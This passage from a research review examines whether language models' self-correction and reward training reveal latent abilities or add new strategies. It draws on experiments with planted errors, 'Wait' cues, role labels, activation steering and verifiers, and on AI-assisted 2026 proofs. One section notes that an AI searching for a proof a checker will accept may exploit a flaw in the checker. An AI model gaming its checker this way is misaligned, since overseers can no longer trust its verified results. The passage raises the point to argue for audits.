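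Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Without its usual long chain of thought, Qwen3-14B, for example, recovered from 11.7% of the planted errors, and adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With the long chain of thought, it recovered from 84.3%. Since "Wait" contains no information about what the error is or how to fix it, the model must already have been able to do most of the correcting. But every test item contained an error, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

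Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several ordinary instruction-tuning collections, the median response contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median counts are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 of these reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%. The tests were mathematical, but over 98% of the traces were not, so the training probably taught the model more about when to check its work than about how to do mathematics. Learning to use an existing ability in this way counts as activation under the working definitions.

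Planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's natural ones. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to catch those errors. For the rest, they may have lacked the knowledge, or they may have had it and not used it even when the error was presented as a user's. We therefore can't infer much from the 64.5% figure about how many everyday mistakes a model could fix if it looked again.

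Models can also correct errors in their reasoning without being asked. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, altered a number, operation or phrase in the first 100 tokens of a model's solution and let it continue. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B still reached the right answer 43.1% of the time, compared with 96.4% without the error. The rate was 12.1% for Gemma 2 27B and 89.3% for DeepSeek-R1, which has had heavy reward training. Many of the planted errors contradicted the problem, which makes them easier to catch than a plausible but mistaken approach. In one solution, Llama identified an overtime rate of 1.5 as an error because the problem gave 1.2.

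The style of the earlier text also affected recovery. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, recovered from errors in its own partial solutions 66.4% of the time, but from errors in another model's only 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ has trouble starting its usual self-checking after text in an unfamiliar style. Similarly, in the cue experiments, "Okay" stopped helping Olmo once the first two paragraphs had set another style.

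### The same claim under a different label

Chat software labels each part of a conversation with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label alone affects whether a model corrects an error. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and told it to audit its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block labelled "memory".

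They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, at least one new label significantly increased how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, and the most effective label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The table gives percentages for two models on arithmetic problems. "Flagged" means the model named the error and rejected it, and "Solved" means its final answer was right.

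| Where the wrong claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: solved | Llama-3.3-70B: flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Also in a calculator's output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Also in a memory block | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

The labels had a large effect on flagging but no significant effect on final answers. When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama never flagged it but still solved 70% of the problems, because it often recalculated the result without mentioning the mistake. With 30 problems per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate rise or fall in final accuracy.

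In Tsui's experiment, by contrast, the position of the error strongly affected the final answer. Tsui's models had no instruction to review their work, while every model in the role-label experiment did. That instruction was apparently enough to make the models recalculate, and the new label mainly affected whether they mentioned the error.

When Chen and colleagues put the second copy in the model's own reasoning, Qwen flagged 23.3% of the errors, compared with 70.0% for the memory block, so repetition was not the main cause. With a block that had the same system role but a nonsense name, Qwen flagged only 30.0%, no more than with plain brackets around the claim. This suggests that the word "memory", and not just the role, accounted for much of the effect. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

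The percentages also cover only problems on which the model had failed to correct the planted claim before the audit. Models that already flag most of their own errors have less to gain. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error under every label, though in only 57 trials.

### Directions inside the network

The change of role has a measurable counterpart inside the network. Tsui recorded the activity at the last token of each planted error and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

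d = (1/N) × Σᵢ (hᵢ,own − hᵢ,user)

Here h is the network's internal activity for error i, and N is the number of errors. Subtracting d from the activity while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own text made the model more likely to correct the error. Subtracting more of d had a larger effect, up to a moderate strength. Subtracting a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. A direction calculated from grade-school problems also worked on other datasets. "Wait" hardly moved the activity along d, so it seems to trigger correction in a different way. Tsui tested this mechanism only in Llama-3.1-8B and one other small model.

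Revision prompts also move a model's internal activity in predictable directions. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked six small models to make their text less toxic and measured how the average activity changed between the first and second response. The change partly matched a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text. When they added it during a first response, with no revision prompt, toxicity fell further than with the prompt.

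They used the same procedure to make responses worse. A strong prompt to write offensively raised Qwen2.5-7B's average toxicity score from 0.017 to 0.778. The mechanism therefore moves text towards whatever the prompt describes, whether or not that improves the answer. These models could also already vary their tone, and there may be no similar direction that would repair a faulty proof.

### Recovering from artificial interference

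In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) induced errors by asking models to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while strengthening an internal feature for an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and began again. It restarted in 7.4% of responses, and the final attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time.

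Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart, so a restart does not by itself show that the model was monitoring its own internal activity. When the researchers gave the text to the same model without any interference, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching test with interference. About 95% of the restarts without interference improved the response, compared with about half when the interference continued.

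Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself drifting raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts still failed to improve the response. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the proportion that helped stayed about the same. Perhaps the continuing interference limited how much either method could help. Training the model under interference, which McKenzie and colleagues did not do, might have made its recoveries better as well as more frequent.

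### Changing course in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" unprompted, abandon an approach and try another. Researchers have called these shifts "aha" moments and taken them as evidence of insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched for such shifts in more than a million responses, mostly from small models during reward training. They used a language model to classify whether each response changed strategy partway through.

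About 6.3% of responses changed course, and these were usually less accurate. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 28.2% of problems when it changed course and 66.1% when it did not. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 20.4% and 54.3%. Changing course did not become more useful as training went on.

These figures do not show that changing course makes answers worse, because a model is more likely to abandon an approach that is failing. Comparing responses to the same problem removes differences in difficulty, and in this comparison the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics was still about eight points lower when it changed course. But even on one problem, the responses that change course may be those that had already gone wrong. A better test would stop a response just before the change and compare continuations that change course with ones that do not.

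The researchers also ran each problem again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 correct ones. Fresh attempts with the original prompt would have corrected and spoiled roughly equal numbers, so the added words probably helped. On cryptic crosswords, the second pass corrected 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004, which is close to what fresh attempts would give.

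The gain in math may come from working step by step rather than from reconsidering, because the added text asks for both. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro could have separated the two effects by running the second pass with only the step-by-step request. For now, their results are compatible with the idea that telling a model to reconsider helps, while a model changing course on its own usually happens in attempts that are already going wrong.

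### A second pass or another independent attempt

Revision requires at least one more response, and the same computation could instead produce independent attempts, usually combined by majority vote. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly on each attempt, a vote among three attempts is right 64.8% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore favors the model's usual answer even more, whether or not it is right. Revision could in principle replace a usual answer that is wrong, provided the model can check it.

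Votes also work poorly on SAT, because a formula can have many solutions and two correct attempts may not match. A more generous comparison assumes that someone always picks the right attempt if there is one. Suppose Mistral Large's independent attempts are as accurate on average as its first answers, at 34.6%. Two attempts would then include a right one for at most

1 − (1 − 0.346)² ≈ 57%

of the formulas, and for fewer if some formulas are harder than others. Revision reached 65.0%. So for this model, the second pass was more useful than a second attempt of the same kind, even with perfect selection. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite finished slightly below the corresponding limits of 94%, 95% and 85%. Perfect selection between two attempts could have matched their scores, but selecting well requires checking too.

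This calculation counts responses, not tokens. A clause-by-clause check may be much longer than a direct answer, and Stav and colleagues did not run independent attempts with the same total number of tokens. Those attempts would also need to include the checking instruction from the start. In the cue experiments, a better opening word helped Olmo more than several extra samples did, so changing how a model works on a problem can help more than having it try again.

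We have less reason to expect revision to beat sampling on tasks that are hard to check. In the multiple-choice and crossword results, many answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with little net gain. Taking a vote among several sampled answers would at least cancel out some of the random errors.

### Which gains need a new strategy to explain them

The gains from "Wait", new labels and internal steering are cases of activation, and no new strategy is needed to explain them. None of these changes contains a method for solving the problem, and the same models could already correct many of the errors when they appeared elsewhere. When revision spoils about as many answers as it repairs, the model may just be trying again rather than correcting errors.

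The SAT gains are the hardest to dismiss, because Mistral Large did better than two ordinary attempts would explain. But the model was prompted to check each clause, which is a familiar operation, and it could then use the failed clauses to adjust its assignment. It may already have known this procedure and not used it in its first answer. To show that a model needed a new strategy, researchers would have to find problems that it solves only after revision, even when the first prompt includes the same checking instructions and the model gets as many tokens and attempts without revising.

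That result would show that the sequence of attempts and checks had let the model combine its abilities in a way that separate attempts had not. It would not show that the model had gained a lasting new ability, because its weights are fixed and a general request to revise is itself a practical way of asking. Correction guided by tests or proof checkers might make such combinations of abilities more likely, because each failure gives the model information it could not reliably produce alone.

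## What outside feedback adds to repeated correction

Suppose a model finds the key step of a proof once in every 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 independent attempts, the step will appear at least once with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On average, about five of those attempts contain the step, but this doesn't help someone who can't tell which five. An attempt picked at random is still right only one time in 1,000, and a majority vote will favour any mistake the model makes more often than it finds the right step. With a program that recognises the right step, the same model succeeds almost every time, with no change to its weights.

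The checker supplies information that the model lacks. When it correctly accepts an attempt that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, it provides about 10 bits of information. A model that revises without feedback has to supply that information itself by recognising the correct step.

A checker also lets the model keep a rare success and build on it. If a proof needs three steps like this one, the model gets all three right in a single attempt about once in a billion tries. If a checker saves each correct step before the model looks for the next, 5,000 tries at each step are enough about 98% of the time. If the model used the same 15,000 tries on complete proofs, it would succeed about 0.0015% of the time. A checker therefore greatly lowers Li and Liu's barrier, a series of steps that are each unlikely.

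### Checkers that make mistakes

These figures assume a perfect checker. Suppose that a share p of attempts is right, and that the checker accepts every right attempt but also a share f of the wrong ones. Then

P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The table uses the same example, with p = 0.001 and 5,000 attempts.

| Share of wrong attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted, on average | Chance that an accepted attempt is right |
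|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 50 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Even if a checker wrongly accepts only 1% of bad attempts, ten of every eleven attempts it accepts here are wrong. Drawing more attempts does not improve this ratio, because right and wrong acceptances increase in proportion. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the chance that an accepted attempt is right from 9% to 91%, but only if the two checkers' mistakes were independent.

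Language models often make poor checkers by this standard. Even the strictest judge in the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues accepted 18% of solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. At that rate, an accepted attempt in this example would be right less than 1% of the time. A model that checks its own work also tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Liangming Pan describes tests in which all six models favoured their own output, more strongly with each round of self-correction. Several approvals from the same model are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

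### Selecting an attempt, locating an error, supplying an idea

Feedback can do more than accept or reject an answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model might write 4 × 7 = 28, then 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 28 − 1 = 24. The reply "wrong" only helps select among attempts, and the model has to produce another. "The last subtraction is wrong" locates the error. "Make 6 from 7, 8 and 8, then multiply by 4" supplies the idea, and the model only has to find that 7 − 8 ÷ 8 is 6.

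Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can reveal the correct one. On a yes/no question, this leaves one possible answer, while in the Game of 24 it rules out just one expression among thousands.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used three reasoning and planning tasks to test self-critique, which they divided into checking a solution, writing a critique and using the critique. The models of the time did poorly at all three steps, and the errors often accumulated until the final answer was worse than the first guess. Results improved when a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong solution, did the checking and wrote the critique. For a plan, such a program can check that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal.

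They also removed the critique altogether. The model made many guesses, the verifier picked out any correct one, and performance was still good. Selection alone could therefore produce good results on these tasks, so a gain from a verifier's detailed comments does not show that the model learned anything from them. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) concludes more broadly that models are good at generating candidate answers and that an outside verifier should certify them.

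The SAT results of Stav and colleagues suggest that newer models need less help when checking is easy, so the old finding that models check badly no longer holds for every task. The argument about selection does not depend on that finding. However well a model checks its own answers, an experimenter still has to compare detailed feedback with a plain verdict over the same number of attempts.

Models do not always make good use of feedback that locates errors. In the word game Wordle, a player has six guesses at a hidden word, and after each guess the game marks which letters are right, misplaced or absent. Stav and colleagues gave 1 point for success on the first guess, less for later ones, and 0 for failure on all six. Mistral Large averaged 0.018 despite the marks, and reviewing its guesses did not help. Reviewing guesses raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's average from 0.088 to 0.275. The game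 provided the same kind of marks with or without a review, so Gemini had probably been failing to use some of the information in them.

### Hints in a long conversation

A person who comments on a model's answers over many turns may select answers, locate errors and supply ideas. People usually stop when the answer is right, which is a form of selection. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, even if it ignores every remark. A question such as "Have you thought about what happens at the boundary?" can also contain the main idea of a solution, particularly when the person asking already knows the answer.

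Researchers could find out what the remarks contributed by rerunning the problem under different conditions, each with the same limit on attempts and tokens.

| What the model receives | What it means if the model succeeds as often as before |
|---|---|
| Only "wrong, try again" after each failure | The person's contribution was selection |
| The place of the first error, with no suggestion | Locating errors was enough |
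| All the original remarks at once, in a new conversation | The earlier attempts were unnecessary, and the remarks may contain the solution |
| Remarks from someone who does not know the solution | The help did not depend on knowing the answer |

The third condition is more informative if the researchers also try it on a weaker model. If a model that normally cannot solve the problem does so with the remarks, the remarks probably contain most of the method. Success in the first condition would count against that explanation, because a bare rejection of one long proof gives almost no information about how to write another.

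### Blow-up in the equations of fluid flow

In 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. These proofs are the hardest case for the view that models only repeat what they saw in training, because nobody had proved the theorems before. To judge how much was new, we need to know which ideas already existed and what the systems got from people or documents.

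The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An internal AI system produced the proof, which OpenAI also released in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

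Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that formal verification in Lean then took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about as much work as one agent running continuously for a century. The order of events suggests that Lean mainly certified the finished argument and did not guide the search. In that case, the agents needed another way to tell promising steps from mistakes, and may have depended heavily on checking one another.

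Part of the background was a strategy that two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed for related equations. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. The method starts from a slowly varying solution and adds a small, rapidly varying correction:

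N(u_lo) = f_lo

N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

The aim is to make the correction to the flow, u_hi, relatively large while keeping the extra force, f_hi, very small. Repeating this with ever finer corrections can produce a flow that blows up under a force that stays smooth. In a post the same week, Tao (2026) adds that the slow part of the flow amplifies the fast part exponentially, while the fast part barely affects the slow one.

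Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster found a variant of this method that gave blow-up under a smooth force for other equations, including the Euler equations for frictionless fluids. Tao thought the variant would likely extend to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Buckmaster relied heavily on AI for the arguments and spent weeks rewriting them to make them readable. In his account, Tao does not say which ideas were theirs and which were the AI's.

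OpenAI's announcement came at almost the same time, and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed about credit and the contributions of people and machines. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. OpenAI's agents started from an idea that others had already developed if Buckmaster is right, and had less help if OpenAI is right, though the published strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was available either way.

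In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up without any outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof of this new theorem as following one of the paths that mathematicians expected. The proof uses a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

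### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can deviate from its expected pattern. Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. Their proof also builds on known ideas, but it contains a better candidate for a new strategy.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials act much like whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, constructs a function with a repeated zero at every point to be counted. If the function can have at most 1,000 zeros, and each point accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, because finding them involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the way the argument requires.

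*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge was combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new, and guided the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers. This led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Each lift would do the job of one repeated zero. Claude suggested that a sum over primes up to X needed a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000. Alpöge describes tens of equally striking contributions and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

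Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were already known. The new idea was to use a very long chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros. Alpöge supplied the direction, and by this account Claude supplied much of what made it work. OpenAI may have contributed too, since Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result about Stepanov determinants that the company announced on 6 October. The account is one participant's recollection, and no experiment shows how far Claude would have got without Alpöge's guidance.

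*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The paper traces the estimate to the theta lifts and established tools from number theory, including Galois representations. The estimate bounds certain sums over primes from one side. Standard analysis then shows that a counterexample to the hypothesis would violate the bound.

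People do not yet fully understand the hard part of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed all 175,187 files of the Lean proof with two independent checking programs. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. The theorem is certain, but any list of the proof's new ideas is provisional, because a simpler version may show that some were unnecessary or closer to older work than they look.

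### The invariant subspace problem

The third proof is short enough that a reader can identify what the model added. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, complex, separable Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) must have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An invariant subspace is one that the operator maps into itself. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis moves most points but maps the axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Claude constructed an operator on a Hilbert space of the required kind that has no such subspace.

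Per Enflo and Charles Read had found such operators in the 1980s, but only in Banach spaces, which need not have angles. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that on 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a more immediate source, a construction from a result that OpenAI had obtained in October. The result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay fixed under every operator that commutes with the given one. Hyperinvariant subspaces are easier to rule out than invariant ones, because an operator can have invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones.

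Both constructions build an operator from finite blocks. OpenAI's method keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator, and these projections alone create invariant subspaces. Claude coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations and had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing.

So the model took an important idea from a document and changed it to solve a harder problem. Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly what was already known and what was new. It would also be the easiest to test, because researchers could give the same model the problem without OpenAI's construction, or the construction without the problem's recent history, and see how often it finds the coupling.

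The proof also shows that an almost perfect checker can still mislead. Lean establishes that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that the formal statement means what people think it means. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore examined the statement as well as the proof, and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces. When the auditors deleted the requirement that the subspaces be closed, which makes the claim false, Lean rejected the proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that checks on that proof likewise ruled out changed definitions and loopholes in the software. An AI system that searches for a proof that a checker will accept needs this kind of audit, because it may find a flaw in the checker first.

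### New theorems and new strategies

These proofs refute the replay view if it means that models can only reproduce solutions from their training text. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which models recombine operations they learned in training, but so is most human mathematics. By the working definitions, a new combination of old operations can be a new reasoning strategy. The overall plan of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof gives little evidence of a new strategy, since it followed an expected path. The chains of theta lifts are much stronger evidence, and the coupled blocks are a smaller but clearer example.

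Even when a strategy is new to mathematics, the model may have been able to produce it before the work began. Claude might have suggested a chain of √X lifts to anyone who brought it to the same point in the argument. If so, the ability came from earlier training, and Alpöge's guidance made it usable. Or the suggestion may have depended on weeks of partial results, saved and checked along the way, that no ordinary prompt would have contained. In that case, the strategy came from the whole process, and the model might not produce it in a new conversation without those notes.

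Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving the same model a different problem where the new idea would help, without any notes from the original work. They could also repeat the search with an earlier version of the model, using the same documents, checker and computing budget. If the later version succeeded and the earlier one still failed after many attempts, the training between the two versions would probably explain the difference.

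## Whether reward training adds strategies the base model lacked

If reward training changes a model's weights and still mostly makes its existing solutions more frequent, we have little reason to expect a general instruction such as "check your answer" to do more.

### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and versions made by applying reward training directly to them. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

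The base model could already solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could, plus some that the trained model could not. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. This is probably because training can reinforce only the correct answers that the model happens to sample. If a rare method does not appear in any of the model's eight attempts at a problem, training rewards more common methods and makes the rare one rarer. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training helped slightly, but the base model still did better when both were given many attempts. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap either.

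To see how much luck contributed, Yue and colleagues read solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the problems. The results for code followed the same pattern, and it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. However, the code comparisons started from models that had already been trained beyond the base stage.

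The method can also detect when training expands what a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a base model fine-tuned on long solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed well above the base model's throughout. Learning from a stronger model's solutions therefore extended what the smaller model could solve, which rewarding a model's own attempts did not do in these runs.

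### What repeated sampling leaves open

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths were all present in the base models already. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a network finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem, the yₜ are the tokens of the solution, and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the network predicted every token with certainty. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most predictable solutions.

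Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model is certain of 980 of them but gives each of the other 20 a probability of only 0.1. The perplexity is 10^(20/1000), or about 1.05, which is very low, yet the base model would write this exact solution only once in 10²⁰ attempts. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the base model could have found the solution, though the calculation doesn't rule that out, because the model might express the same reasoning in many other ways.

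Wen and colleagues dispute the large-k result itself. On their measure, CoT-Pass@k, the reward-trained model kept its lead over the base model at large k. But that result depends on a judge that missed wrong numbers in the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues.

### Exaggerating the base model's preferences

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed how a base model generates text and measured how much of the benefit of training this reproduced. Their main tests used Qwen3-4B-Base on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with at most 8,192 tokens per response. Reward training had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. For each method, they calculated a recovery rate:

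R = (pass@1 with the method − pass@1 of the base model) / (pass@1 of the trained model − pass@1 of the base model)

A method that brings the base model to about 14.7% therefore recovers half of the gain.

If training only made the base model's most likely solutions more frequent, sampling that favours likely responses should have a similar effect. Power sampling does this by drawing each response with a probability proportional to p(y | x)^α, where p(y | x) is the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. Zhang and colleagues set α to 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another became 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. Because listing every possible response is infeasible, the sampler approximates this distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting the changes.

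On MATH-500, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, a recovery of 17.7%. For two other pairs of models, it recovered 19.2% and 26.7%. On the AIME, it did no better overall than always picking the most probable token. It also seemed to work less well on long responses, since the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

This counts against one simple account of reward training, but not against activation in general. Power sampling favours outputs the model already gives high probability, whether or not they are correct. If a correct method starts out 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one, power sampling with α = 4 makes it a trillion times less likely. Reward training favours outputs the checker marks correct, so it can make the same method the more common of the two, as in the example based on Li and Liu's formula. It can therefore bring out a latent solution that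 power sampling would make even rarer.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the trained model together on the same text. When both models had the same most probable next token, the program sampled a token from the base model. When they differed, it used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain on the AIME (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain across the three pairs of models.

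The table gives results on the AIME in percent. A disagreement is a position where the two models' most probable tokens differ.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Response starts with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51 |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5 |
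| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 | −59 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100 |

Replacing 4 percent of the tokens can affect much more of a response. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 of them, and the base model had to continue from each one. In one successful solution, just after 404 and 405 were added to get 809, the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the solution went on to check for double-counting. A person who raised that question at that point would be contributing an important idea. But Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

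All of the combined responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, and the later replacements added another 5.2 points to pass@1, or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's own top token at the disagreements gave less than a third of this extra benefit, so picking tokens less randomly was not enough, and the trained model's particular choices mattered.

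The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefit with fixed rules. One rule inserted "Wait" when the base model started a new section heading right after a formula, which cut pass@1 to less than half. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

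In Tsui's experiments, adding "Wait" helped a great deal, but Tsui put it directly after a known error. A fixed rule often interrupts correct reasoning with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's ability to detect errors in its reasoning. They tested only simple rules for inserting the word, and a learned rule might do better.

In a separate run, they gave the models up to 256 attempts at each AIME problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

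| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Combined | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model eventually caught up with the trained one, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. But the combination, which chose between the two models at each token, solved more problems than the trained model did. Choosing once per response reached only 61.5%. The trained model's choices evidently helped on some problems it seldom solved alone, so its own pass@256 understates the value of what it learned. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% interval just includes zero. The result doesn't show that training created strategies the base model lacked.

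### Why one word did more in other experiments

By the same formula, the cue that Wang and colleagues gave Olmo recovered 109% of the gain on MATH-500 but only 49% on the 2024 AIME. The gap seems to be due to difficulty. Getting the model to start working through a problem may be nearly enough when the problem is easy, but hard problems also require good decisions along the way.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran reward training with the cue already in place, so that training could improve only what came after it. On MATH-500, this added little. With ordinary reward training, Olmo took about 100 steps and Qwen3-14B about 50 to reach the accuracy that the cue gave immediately.

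But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because on the same AIME problems Qwen3-14B did better with its cue than after reward training. One reason may be that its reward training was weaker. Wang and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on MATH problems, while Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller model for 460 steps on a generally harder collection. If weaker training produces a smaller gain, a cue recovers a larger share of that gain.

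The token limit may also matter. Wang and colleagues allowed 31,744 tokens per response, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192. A cue that leads to longer working may help less under the lower limit. The two studies also used models of different sizes, and the smaller one may have had less latent ability to call up. Running both models with the same token limit and training problems would help separate these explanations.

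### Problems that only the trained model solves

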